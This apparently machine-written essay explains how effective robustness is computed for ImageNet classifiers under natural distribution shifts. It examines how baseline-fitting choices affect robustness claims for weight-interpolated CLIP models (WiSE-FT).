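# Effective robustness as a measure of what weight interpolation gains, and where the measure misleads

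## What does effective robustness measure?

Effective robustness measures how well a machine-learning model keeps its accuracy on data that differ from its usual test data. It is the model's accuracy on an unfamiliar test set minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the ordinary one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defined it for image classifiers. Researchers have since used it to support the claim that weight interpolation, which averages the parameters of two versions of one neural network, produces a more robust model than the version one would otherwise have used.

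Most of this work concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier assigns each photograph to one class, and its accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly. The reference test set contains images gathered in the same way as the training or fine-tuning data. Here that means ImageNet's validation images, which most papers use for testing. A shifted test set uses the same task but with images gathered in a different way. A model's reference accuracy is its accuracy on the reference test set, and its shifted accuracy is its accuracy on a shifted test set.

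Many papers instead write "in-distribution" (ID) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, avoid these terms because some of the models they test were not trained on ImageNet, so it would be odd to call ImageNet "in-distribution" for them.

In a synthetic shift, researchers alter existing images by adding noise, blur or tiny adversarial changes to the pixels. In a natural shift, they use unaltered images from a different source. The argument over weight interpolation is mostly about natural shifts. For these, Taori and colleagues use only test sets whose labels people have carefully checked, so that a drop in accuracy reflects the classifier and not bad labels. They also cite an experiment in which humans scored about equally well on ImageNet and on one of the shifted sets. In their view, an ideal classifier should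 show no large gap either.

### Zero-shot models, fine-tuning and weight interpolation

These models start from CLIP or a similar model. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Its developers trained the pair on images and captions from the web, so that an image and its own caption get similar numbers and mismatched pairs do not. To classify a photograph, one writes a caption for every class ("a photo of a lemon") and picks the class whose caption best matches the image. CLIP needs no labelled ImageNet examples for this. A pretrained model used this way on a task it was not trained for is called a zero-shot model.

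Fine-tuning means training the model further on labelled examples of the task, either by adjusting every weight in the image network or by freezing that network and training only a final layer on top of it. Both methods raise reference accuracy, often by a lot, but may not raise shifted accuracy. In figures from CLIP's developers that Wortsman and colleagues reprint, training a final layer raised one large CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 85.4%, while its average over five shifted test sets fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. Accuracy fell on four of the five sets and rose on ImageNetV2, from 70.1% to 75.9%.

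Weight interpolation starts from both models. Write θ0 for the weights of the zero-shot model and θ1 for the weights of the fine-tuned one. The interpolated model uses

(1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1

where the mixing coefficient α runs from 0 (pure zero-shot) to 1 (pure fine-tuned) and the averaging happens weight by weight. Wortsman and colleagues call the method WiSE-FT. Its purpose is to combine the fine-tuned model's reference accuracy with the zero-shot model's shifted accuracy in a single network that costs no more to run.

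### The five shifted test sets

The main experiments on WiSE-FT use five natural shifts from ImageNet, and they differ from one another a good deal.

ImageNetV2 is the mildest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to recreate the ImageNet test set. They went back to Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period, gave paid annotators the original labelling task and kept 10,000 images. A wide range of classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, though their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) cite a later analysis that corrects for statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was built and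 puts the drop at 3.6%. The absolute size of the gap therefore depends on fine details of image selection, which is one reason to compare models with each other and not with a perfect score.

The same paper by Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, cartoons, origami, toys and tattoos. ImageNet's makers had told their annotators to collect only photographs, so ImageNet-R consists of images that the reference data deliberately exclude.

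Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch entirely from sketch-like images. It matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and size, with about 50,000 images over all 1,000 classes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R, and Hendrycks and colleagues copied its line drawings into ImageNet-R after removing mirrored duplicates, black images and one class collected by mistake. A method's gains on the two sets are therefore not fully independent.

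Crowdworkers took the photographs of objects in ObjectNet to order. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), ObjectNet's makers controlled the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. The dataset shares 113 classes with ImageNet. One critic has found problems with its labels, but Taori and colleagues note that he also found that a substantial drop in accuracy remains after allowing for them.

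ImageNet-A differs from the other test sets because its creators selected the images by their effect on a particular model. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of user-labelled photographs and discarded every one that a ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, got right. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained. A second pass for variety cut them to 1,452, and graduate students chose 80 by hand. The full set has 7,500 unmodified images in 200 classes. A DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scores around 2% on it, against an estimated 90% for the graduate students. The filter still affects the results, though. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

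When a shifted test set covers only some of the classes, researchers usually compute reference accuracy on the same classes. A ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet's images when choosing among all 1,000 classes, but 7.9% when the test is limited to the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. Comparing its full-ImageNet score with its ImageNet-R score would therefore mix the effect of the artwork with the effect of an easier set of classes.

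### From shifted accuracy to ρ and τ

Higher shifted accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model is more robust. Reference accuracy is a confounder, because it raises shifted accuracy whether or not the model is especially robust. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on the reference test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model's shifted accuracy is one point higher, but it lost 14 points between the two test sets and the first lost only 5. The extra point may only reflect that the second model was a better classifier to begin with. Taori and colleagues complain that much earlier work presented higher shifted accuracy as a gain in robustness without checking for the effect of reference accuracy.

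Counting the points lost does not fully solve the problem either. Recht and colleagues found that AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% on ImageNet to 44.0% on ImageNetV2, a loss of 12.5 points, while the best model of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of 10.7. Both models lie close to a line on which ImageNetV2 accuracy is about 1.11 times ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. Because the line has a slope above one, models on it lose fewer points as their ImageNet accuracy rises. It is fairer to compare a model with others of the same reference accuracy.

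Effective robustness, ρ, puts that question into a formula. For a model f,

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ref(f))

where acc_ref and acc_shift are the model's reference and shifted accuracy, and β is the baseline trend, a function that predicts the second from the first. Taori and colleagues fit β, on rescaled accuracies, to the baseline models: ordinary classifiers trained on the reference data without any robustness method. A model on the trend has ρ = 0, and a model above it has positive ρ.

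The line from Recht and colleagues gives a rough illustration, although it uses plain percentages and must be extrapolated beyond the accuracies it was fitted to. It predicts 68.6% on the shifted set for a model at 80% and 79.7% for a model at 90%. The first model in the example above then has ρ = 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points and the second has ρ = 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points, so the second model is more accurate on the shifted set but has lower effective robustness.

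Relative robustness, τ, is simpler. If f′ is the model that results from applying some robustness intervention to f, then

τ(f′) = acc_shift(f′) − acc_shift(f)

ρ measures how much better a model does under the shift than ordinary models that are equally accurate on the reference test set. τ measures how much the intervention changed accuracy under the shift.

ρ depends on the baseline models used to fit the trend. τ involves no trend, so it doesn't depend on those models, but it does depend on which model we treat as the untouched one. For an interpolated model, that could be the zero-shot model or the fine-tuned model, and the choice can change τ. The CLIP figures above are simpler because the zero-shot model is the only candidate. Relative to it, training a final layer had an average τ of −1.5 points over the five shifted sets.

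### What the 2020 study found

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. They count 78 standard models, 86 with some robustness intervention (adversarial training, special data augmentation, changes of architecture) and 30 trained on substantially more data than ImageNet. Those groups add up to 194, ten fewer than the stated total. The conditions included seven natural shifts, among them ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and many synthetic ones. The paper also reports results for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as a supplement.

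Most interventions added little effective robustness on the natural shifts. Models with newer architectures or more sophisticated augmentation tended to land on the trend, so their accuracy under shift was about what their standard accuracy predicted. Effective robustness on synthetic shifts was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on natural ones. Across the non-standard models, ρ on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with ρ on image corruptions and −0.05 with ρ on adversarial attacks.

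The main exception was training on more, and more diverse, data. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, these had the clearest positive ρ on ImageNetV2:

| Model | Extra training data | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | 2.1% |
| ResNeXt (several) | 1 billion Instagram images | about 1.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | JFT-300M, 300 million images held by Google | 1.1% |
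| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | −0.23% |

These are differences between percentages, so 2.1% means 2.1 points of accuracy. They are small. The EfficientNet, for example, loses 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, where the trend predicts a loss of 8.6. The models in the last two rows were trained on the same very large dataset with opposite results, so the amount of data alone cannot explain effective robustness, though the models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison is not a clean one. Taori and colleagues also tried training on less data, using as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet's images or an eighth of its classes. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the trend. They suggest that random subsets of one dataset may be a poor imitation of a larger and more varied one.

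Effective robustness is much larger on ImageNet-R. Some models trained on extra data reach ρ = 29.1%, though Taori and colleagues warn that a billion social-media images may well contain the artwork that ImageNet excludes. Interventions also do better there, which led to a disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues combined two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, and cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2% with almost no change on the matching ImageNet classes. They took this as clear evidence that such interventions can help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues ran the DeepAugment models through their own testbed and confirmed a large effect on ImageNet-R (ρ of 10.2% and 11.2% for two versions), but found none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. I read these results as compatible, because an augmentation that scrambles texture helps with drawings and paintings, but there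 is no reason it should help with new photographs. The results do rule out treating robustness as a single quantity that a method either has or lacks.

### A high ρ can belong to a worse model

ρ compares a model with others of equal reference accuracy, so losing accuracy on the reference test set can raise a model's ρ, provided the model loses accuracy more slowly on the shifted test set.

The clearest case in the 2020 study involves adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an algorithm has subtly altered to cause mistakes. The models were tested on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which consists of short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to a person. Reference accuracy is accuracy on one anchor frame per run. For shifted accuracy, a run counts as a miss if the model gets any of up to 20 neighbouring frames wrong. On average, adversarially trained models did worse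 on the shifted frames than the plain models they came from (τ = −8.5%), even though their average ρ of 6.7% looks like a success.

The two averages cover different sets of models. The 6.7% is for all the adversarially trained models, while the −8.5% is for only those built on a ResNet-50, whose average ρ was 4.3%. Shifted accuracy is the trend's prediction plus ρ, so τ must equal the change in the prediction plus the change in ρ. If the plain ResNet-50 lies on the trend, then a ρ of 4.3 and a τ of −8.5 mean that adversarial training reduced reference accuracy enough to lower the predicted shifted accuracy by about 12.8 points. The actual shifted accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

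The same thing happens on ImageNet-R in the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues report. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's error from 7.9% to 25.1% on the matching ImageNet classes and from 63.9% to 68.6% on ImageNet-R, so the gap between the two narrowed from 56.0 points to 43.5. But a different adversarially trained model in the study by Taori and colleagues had ρ = 22.7% and τ = +5.7% on ImageNet-R, so its shifted accuracy improved, although its reference accuracy fell.

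The model with the largest ρ in the table above, the ResNet-152 with 11,000 classes, scores 76.2% on ImageNet. The study's two ordinary ResNet-152s score 77.4% and 78.3%, with ρ close to zero. These values put the 11,000-class model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 between theirs, so a user who cared only about ImageNetV2 would have no clear reason to prefer it.

Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful intervention should have both positive ρ and positive τ. A model with only positive τ may just be a better classifier in general, and one with only positive ρ may not be worth using. Few of their 204 models met both conditions, and none had both a large ρ and a large τ. Some models met the conditions on one test set but not on another. For instance, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had ρ = 5.4% and τ = 6.3% on another set of video frames, YTBB-Robust, but no comparable benefit on ImageNetV2.

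## How is the baseline trend fitted, and how much does the choice matter?

Effective robustness is measured accuracy minus predicted accuracy, so anything that raises the prediction lowers ρ by the same amount. If β rises by two points at 80% reference accuracy, every model at 80% loses two points of ρ, even though the models haven't changed. The prediction comes from an ordinary regression, but researchers make several decisions before running it, and each can change the result.

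### Fitting the line

Taori and colleagues fit a separate trend for each shifted test set. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the baseline models. In the 2020 study these are the "standard" models, trained only on ImageNet and without a robustness method.
2. Match the classes. For ObjectNet, reference accuracy is accuracy on the ImageNet validation images from the 113 shared classes.
3. Rewrite each accuracy x, as a fraction between 0 and 1, on the logit scale: logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). Each baseline model becomes a point (r, s), where r is its rewritten reference accuracy and s its rewritten shifted accuracy.
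4. Run least squares. This finds the slope w and intercept b for which the squared vertical distances between the points and the line s = w·r + b have the smallest sum.
5. Transform back to accuracies: β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b), where expit(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) undoes the logit.

The subtraction that gives ρ then takes place in ordinary percentage points.

The quantity x/(1 − x) is the odds of a correct answer. When w = 1, the shift multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, e^b. In an invented example with w = 1 and b = −0.6, that factor is about 0.55. A model with 80% reference accuracy gets four images right for each one it gets wrong. The line predicts that it will get 2.2 right for each one wrong on the shifted set, an accuracy of 68.7%. For a model at 60%, the line predicts 45.2%. The weaker model loses 14.8 points and the stronger one 11.3, even though the shift cuts their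 odds by the same factor.

### Why the logit scale?

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, but a sloping straight line fitted to plain percentages eventually does. The logit avoids this by stretching the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best straight lines in their data. The probit, which is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, has nearly the same effect. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used probit axes to study more than 3,000 trained models and found that either transformation made the trends substantially more precise.

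We can see how the scale affects ρ by drawing three lines, each straight on its own scale, through the two predictions above (45.2% at 60% and 68.7% at 80%).

| Reference accuracy | Predicted, plain percentages | Predicted, probit scale | Predicted, logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| 70% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 56.2% |
| 80% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| 87% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
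| 95% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 91.2% |

Fitting the line on logit or probit scales gives almost the same ρ, but fitting it on plain percentages changes the result. The plain-percentage line raises ρ by about 1.7 points for a model at 87% and by nearly 5 points for a model at 95%. Between the two anchor points it lowers ρ by a smaller amount, 0.8 points at 70%.

Something similar happens with real data. The EfficientNet-L2 in the 2020 study, which has one of the study's largest positive results on ImageNetV2, scores 88.3% on ImageNet and about 80.8% on ImageNetV2. The study's logit line predicts 79.7%, which gives the reported ρ of 1.1 points. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to plain percentages predicts about 77.8%, which would give a ρ of about 3.0 points, nearly three times as large. The two lines were also fitted to different models and to test images with different file compression,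 so the scale may not account for the whole difference.

Fitting the trend on the logit scale assumes that the predicted gap closes as reference accuracy approaches 100%, because any rising line on that scale goes to 0% at one end and 100% at the other. Suppose 5% of the labels in a shifted set were wrong. A perfect classifier would then score about 95%, but β would keep rising towards 100%, so very accurate models would get a negative ρ because of the label errors rather than a lack of robustness.

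The scale also changes which models most influence the fitted line. A one-point deviation from the line at 90% accuracy is 2.8 times as large on the logit scale as one at 50%, and it counts nearly eight times as much in the fit because least squares uses squared distances. The same is true near 10%.

### How certain are the points and the line?

These plots have two kinds of error bar. The bars on individual models are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which treat each test image as an independent trial that the model passes or fails. If a model gets k of n images right, the interval contains every true accuracy at which neither a score of k or higher nor a score of k or lower would be too improbable. For a model at 70% on ImageNetV2's 10,000 images, the 95% interval is about 0.9 points either way. ImageNet-Vid-Robust, one of the video test sets, has only 1,109 images, so the interval for a model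 with the same accuracy would be about 2.7 points either way.

Taori and colleagues draw 99.5% confidence intervals in their main plots, while Miller and colleagues draw 95% intervals, as do Wortsman and colleagues. For the same data, the 99.5% bars are about 1.4 times as long, so readers can't compare the plots by eye.

Taori and colleagues use a bootstrap to measure how much the line depends on which baseline models happened to be in the set. They draw a new set of models at random from the baseline models, allowing repeats, and refit the line. After 1,000 refits, they shade the region that covers 95% of the results. The bootstrap doesn't show what would happen with a different type of model, and it treats closely related models as independent evidence. Of the 88 models labeled standard in the study's published list, 20 are versions of ResNet-50, and eight of those were trained on only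 part of ImageNet. The study's text counts 78 standard models, ten fewer than the list, which explains why the group sizes in the text add up to 194 and not 204.

The standard models' own values of ρ show how far an ordinary model can stray from the line, which neither error bar measures. On ImageNetV2 they range from about −0.9 for a wide ResNet-101 to +1.0 for two early Inception networks. Two standard ResNet-50s from different research groups have ρ = −0.77 and ρ = +0.31, although their ImageNet accuracies are within half a point of each other. A ρ of one point on ImageNetV2 is therefore about the size of the differences between training runs that nobody would call robustness interventions. Among standard models above 80% the scatter is smaller, roughly −0.6 to +0.5, so a value of 1.5 points stands out there.

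The usual measure of fit is r², the share of the variation in the baseline models' accuracy on the shifted test set that the line explains. Taori and colleagues report 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for single frames from YTBB-Robust. They suspect that YTBB-Robust has the worst fit because its categories match ImageNet's poorly, and they also cite the small size of the video sets.

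At an r² of 0.95, the typical distance from the line is still 22% of the overall spread in shifted accuracy, measured on the logit scale, and at 0.83 it is 41%. r² also depends on how varied the models are. Adding much weaker models widens the spread and can raise r² without bringing any of the other models closer to the line. The r² for ImageNetV2 is 1.00 despite the scatter of about a point in either direction because the standard models range widely, from AlexNet at 56.5% to an EfficientNet at 84.7%.

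### Which models count as baseline?

The rule in the 2020 study is harder to apply than to state. Taori and colleagues count EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment as standard models but CutMix models as robustness interventions, although both methods alter training images to improve a classifier. AutoAugment applies a learned mix of distortions, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another.

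The choice of baseline models hardly matters on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix has ρ = −1.1, so moving it into the baseline would lower the line slightly near 79% accuracy and raise the ρ of other models there by a small fraction of a point. The choice matters more on ImageNet-R, because some interventions reach a ρ of 10 or even 20 points. The adversarially trained models among them have low reference accuracy, so adding them to the baseline would raise the line at the low end and flatten its slope. This would lower the prediction for the most accurate models and raise their ρ.

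Wortsman and colleagues describe the baseline slightly differently, as models trained only on the reference data. Read literally, that includes adversarially trained models if they were trained only on ImageNet. Both definitions exclude CLIP, which was trained on other data.

For weight interpolation, the most important choice is to exclude pretrained models from the baseline fit. Wortsman and colleagues observe that zero-shot models lie on a different line from models trained on ImageNet. Fitting β to the zero-shot models would give them a ρ near zero and make ordinary ImageNet models look unusually fragile. One can also fit several kinds of model together by predicting shifted accuracy from accuracy on two reference test sets, one for each source of training data.

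Miller and colleagues found two linear trends in iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs whose test images come from cameras the model has not seen. Models pretrained on ImageNet follow one trend and models trained from scratch follow the other. A line fits the 66 pretrained models fairly well (R² of 0.88) and the 63 others poorly (0.54). Whichever group a researcher uses as the baseline, the other will tend to have a nonzero ρ because its models were initialised differently.

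### What do very weak models do to the line?

Fitting a baseline requires models with a wide range of accuracies, since models with similar accuracies give little information about the slope. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) explicitly require this in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. For ImageNet, they took the published results of Recht and colleagues and added several low-accuracy models from scikit-learn, a software library of mostly simple learning methods. Their β therefore differs slightly from the one in the 2020 study, although they define ρ the same way.

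Some evidence suggests that including weak models in the fit is safe. Miller and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and other older methods follow the same trend as modern neural networks when tested on a re-creation of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Neural networks trained on as little as 1% of the data also followed it.

Weak models have a lot of leverage, though, because a point far from the centre of the data can tilt the whole line. Tilting the invented line around 70% so that w falls from 1 to 0.9 lowers the prediction at 87% from 78.6% to 76.8%, which raises ρ by 1.8 points for every model at that accuracy. Weak models flatten the line like this if they score better under the shift than the stronger models' trend implies. If they score worse, they make it steeper and reduce the ρ of accurate models.

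Models near chance flatten the fitted line in a predictable way. A model that guesses among 200 classes scores 0.5% on both test sets, but the invented line predicts 0.27% for it on the shifted set, so guessing models sit above the line and reduce its slope when they are included in the fit. This happens because the logit scale has its lower end at zero accuracy, while the real floor is chance. The error is only visible for models close to that floor.

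### Extrapolation beyond the best baseline model

The most accurate standard model in the 2020 study scores 84.7% on ImageNet. The largest CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned end to end reaches 86.2%, and interpolation raises this to 86.8% with α = 0.5 and 87.1% with the best α for ImageNet. With the 2020 baseline, all three CLIP models lie beyond the data used to fit the line, so β is extrapolated for them.

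A line on plain percentages that agrees with the logit line from the invented example at 60% and 84.7% differs from it by only 0.6 points at 87.1%. The extrapolation is short, so the choice of curve should not decide whether an interpolated model has a large positive ρ on the full set of ImageNet classes. At 95% the same two lines differ by 3.5 points, in favour of plain percentages. As models improve and the baseline stays where it was in 2020, ρ depends more and more on the choice of curve.

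High accuracy also limits how large ρ can be. If the trend predicts 91.2%, ρ cannot exceed 8.8 points, while for a model with 60% accuracy on the reference test set, the same invented line leaves room for almost 55. A fall in ρ as a model becomes more accurate can partly reflect this ceiling.

### Matching the classes

Measuring reference accuracy on the wrong classes can badly distort ρ. For example, putting a ResNet-50's accuracy on all 1,000 classes into a trend fitted to the 200 easier classes used in ImageNet-R makes β far too low and ρ far too high.

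Using full-ImageNet accuracy for both the line and the model under test causes a subtler problem. Taori and colleagues drew their plots this way as a check and concluded that matching the classes does not skew their results. That is reassuring for models that were trained on the same data and have low accuracy on the same classes. But if a model makes most of its mistakes in classes absent from the shifted set, its overall reference accuracy will be low, so the line will predict too low an accuracy on the shifted set and the model's ρ will be too high. If a model is instead weak on the shared classes, its ρ will be too low.

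Class matching also has a drawback, because it pushes reference accuracy towards 100%. In the plot for YTBB-Robust, the reference axis runs only from about 95% to 99%, while shifted accuracy covers roughly 25 points. An error of 0.2 points in a model's reference accuracy can move its predicted shifted accuracy by more than a point. The differences between scales at 95% in the table above also apply to class-matched sets like this one, even though no standard model comes near 95% on the full ImageNet.

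Zero-shot results also depend on the class names in the captions. Wortsman and colleagues use ImageNet's class names in their main results and note that using ObjectNet's own names can raise zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.3 points. If reference accuracy is still measured with ImageNet's names, ρ rises by the full 2.3 points.

### Why ImageNet-A needs two lines

The ResNet-50 used to filter ImageNet-A's photographs scores zero on them by construction, and zero can't be plotted on a logit scale because logit(0) is minus infinity. Across the standard models, ImageNet-A accuracy stays almost flat up to the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy and then rises sharply, a shape that Taori and colleagues call a "knee".

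A single straight line through a curve like this would be too high in the middle and too low at both ends, so the most accurate models would seem robust only because of the poor fit. Taori and colleagues therefore break the trend at the ResNet-50's accuracy and fit each side separately. With this fit, they found that robustness interventions on a ResNet-50 made little difference to its accuracy on ImageNet-A.

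Above the break, the baseline still rises at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each point of reference accuracy, so small errors in reference accuracy become large errors in β. The 200 matching classes have 10,000 validation images, which gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.4 points either way for reference accuracy. That alone shifts β by more than three points. The uncertainty in comparing models is probably smaller, because they are all tested on the same images and an easy sample raises most of their scores together. Even so, a ρ of two or three points on ImageNet-A means much less than the same value on ImageNetV2.

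The position of the break is also specific to this dataset, which was filtered against a ResNet-50. The break therefore belongs at that model's accuracy, and a dataset filtered against a stronger model would need its break further to the right.

### Averaging over several test sets

Wortsman and colleagues often plot accuracy averaged over all five shifted sets against ImageNet accuracy. Each set has its own trend line, and the average of several logit lines is not itself a logit line.

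Fitting a single logit line to accuracy averaged over several shifted sets causes little error when each set's trend is smooth. For example, if one set has no drop in accuracy and another has a very severe shift, with w = 1 and b = −3, a line drawn through their averaged predictions at 60% and 80% is only 0.4 points too low at 95%. ImageNet-A causes a larger error because its trend bends sharply and it makes up a fifth of the average. Above the bend, it adds at least 1.6 points to the average for each extra point of accuracy on the matching classes, and a single line fitted to weak and strong models together will miss some of that rise. Both errors raise the ρ of the most accurate models. Computing ρ separately on each set and averaging the results avoids the problem.

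Averaging also gives more weight to sets on which models differ a lot. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned their largest CLIP model end to end, its average accuracy across the five shifted sets fell by 4.8 points. About half of that drop came from ImageNet-A alone, where accuracy fell by 12.3 points.

### Is any good fit good enough?

Reviewers raised some of these concerns before the 2020 study appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One found a predictor fitted to so many models cumbersome and was not convinced it was the best way to control for accuracy. The same reviewer noticed the switch to a piecewise line for ImageNet-A and asked what users should do if a future dataset didn't fit the usual line either. A more enthusiastic reviewer accepted this point but thought future users could be expected to look at their data first, and that a bad fit might even indicate an interesting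 new test set.

The authors replied that the baseline depends on the trend among models without a robustness intervention, and that any regression method that fits these standard models well will do. They said that a straight or piecewise line on the logit scale had fitted best in practice.

The choice of regression matters little where standard models are plentiful and close to the trend. Two curves that pass through the middle of a dense, narrow band of points can't be far apart, so they give nearly the same ρ. On ImageNetV2, between about 70% and 84% accuracy, the choice should change ρ by less than the difference between two separately trained ResNet-50s.

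The reply is not enough outside that region. Two curves can fit the standard models equally well and still diverge beyond the last one, so we can't use the quality of the fit to choose between them. On YTBB-Robust, reference accuracy alone doesn't give a very good fit, and some other shifts have no usable trend at all. The reply also depends on having the right list of standard models. A regression can fit the pretrained iWildCam models well even if they were the wrong models to compare against.

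The choice of baseline, scale or regression doesn't affect the comparison between two models with the same reference accuracy. β is the same for both, so the difference between their values of ρ is the difference between their shifted accuracies. The further apart two models are in reference accuracy, the more the comparison depends on the slope of the fitted line between those accuracies. A careful report of ρ would therefore give the models' reference accuracies, name the baseline models and state the range of their accuracies.

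## What do the robustness claims for weight interpolation rest on?

Claims about weight interpolation compare the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model and the interpolated model, which averages the weights of the other two. In the best-known experiment, the fine-tuned and interpolated models are within a point of each other in reference accuracy, while the zero-shot model is about ten points behind. The baseline trend therefore matters little when comparing the interpolated model with the fine-tuned one, but a great deal when comparing it with the zero-shot one.

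### How ρ changes during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured ρ after every epoch (one pass through the training images) of fine-tuning. Most of their models were Big Transfer networks, which are large ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k or JFT. They fine-tuned some models on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and fine-tuned others on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its re-creation, CIFAR-10.1.

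In the pretrained models, ρ rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then faded. Networks that started from random weights had no significant ρ at any stage. The rise and fall appeared with different architectures, learning rates and loss functions, and differed little between fine-tuning the whole network and fine-tuning only the final layer.

Effective robustness (ρ) decreased by different amounts on different shifted test sets. One large ResNet, pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet, ended with no ρ on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Differences in training can't explain this because the same model was tested on all three, and Andreassen and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

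ρ can fall even while accuracy on the shifted data rises. In these experiments, reference and shifted accuracy both kept rising while ρ shrank, because shifted accuracy rose by less than the trend predicted. The large CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned shows the same pattern on ImageNetV2, where its accuracy rises from 70.5% to 76.8%. On the other four shifted sets its accuracy falls, by between 3.0 points (ImageNet-Sketch) and 12.3 points (ImageNet-A). People describe both cases as lost robustness, even though shifted accuracy falls only in the second.

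Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of keeping ρ high at high accuracy, and none worked. In one experiment, they tested whether a model loses ρ because it forgets its pretraining. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 until it reached 92% accuracy, by which point its ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 69% to 39%. Then they repeated the fine-tuning with a replay buffer, which mixes ImageNet images in with the CIFAR-10 ones. The model kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, but it retained no more ρ than it had without the buffer.

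Forgetting is still a common explanation for the loss of robustness. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adopts it and lists weight averaging among the established methods for recovering what fine-tuning loses. The replay experiment is evidence against the simplest version, in which remembering the old task would be enough to preserve ρ. But that experiment used a small network and small images, and CLIP may lose something else.

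The other remedies changed the labels or the choice of training images. Keeping the pretrained model's 1,000 ImageNet classes as the targets for CIFAR-10 made no significant difference, with or without replay. Fine-tuning on the hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher ρ but lower final accuracy. Gradually dropping the easy images during training had no visible effect on ρ. Switching to hard images at the end raised ρ but lowered reference accuracy.

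### What Wortsman and colleagues found

The main WiSE-FT experiment uses CLIP ViT-L/14@336px. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of its image network on ImageNet, starting with the zero-shot classifier as the final layer. They then averaged the original and fine-tuned weights. Changing the mixing coefficient α requires no further training, so they could test 21 values from 0 to 1.

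| Accuracy, % | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Interpolated, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The interpolated model scores higher than both the fine-tuned and zero-shot models on all six test sets. Its relative robustness τ, averaged over the five shifts, is +8.3 points measured from the fine-tuned model and +3.5 points measured from the zero-shot model.

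More than a third of the gain over the fine-tuned model comes from ImageNet-A (14.5 points), and ImageNetV2 contributes the least (2.7 points). About half the gain over the zero-shot model comes from ImageNetV2 (9.0 points), while ImageNet-R improves by only 0.4 points. So interpolation mostly recovers the accuracy that fine-tuning lost on the more unusual images, and on ImageNetV2 it also keeps the benefit of training on ImageNet.

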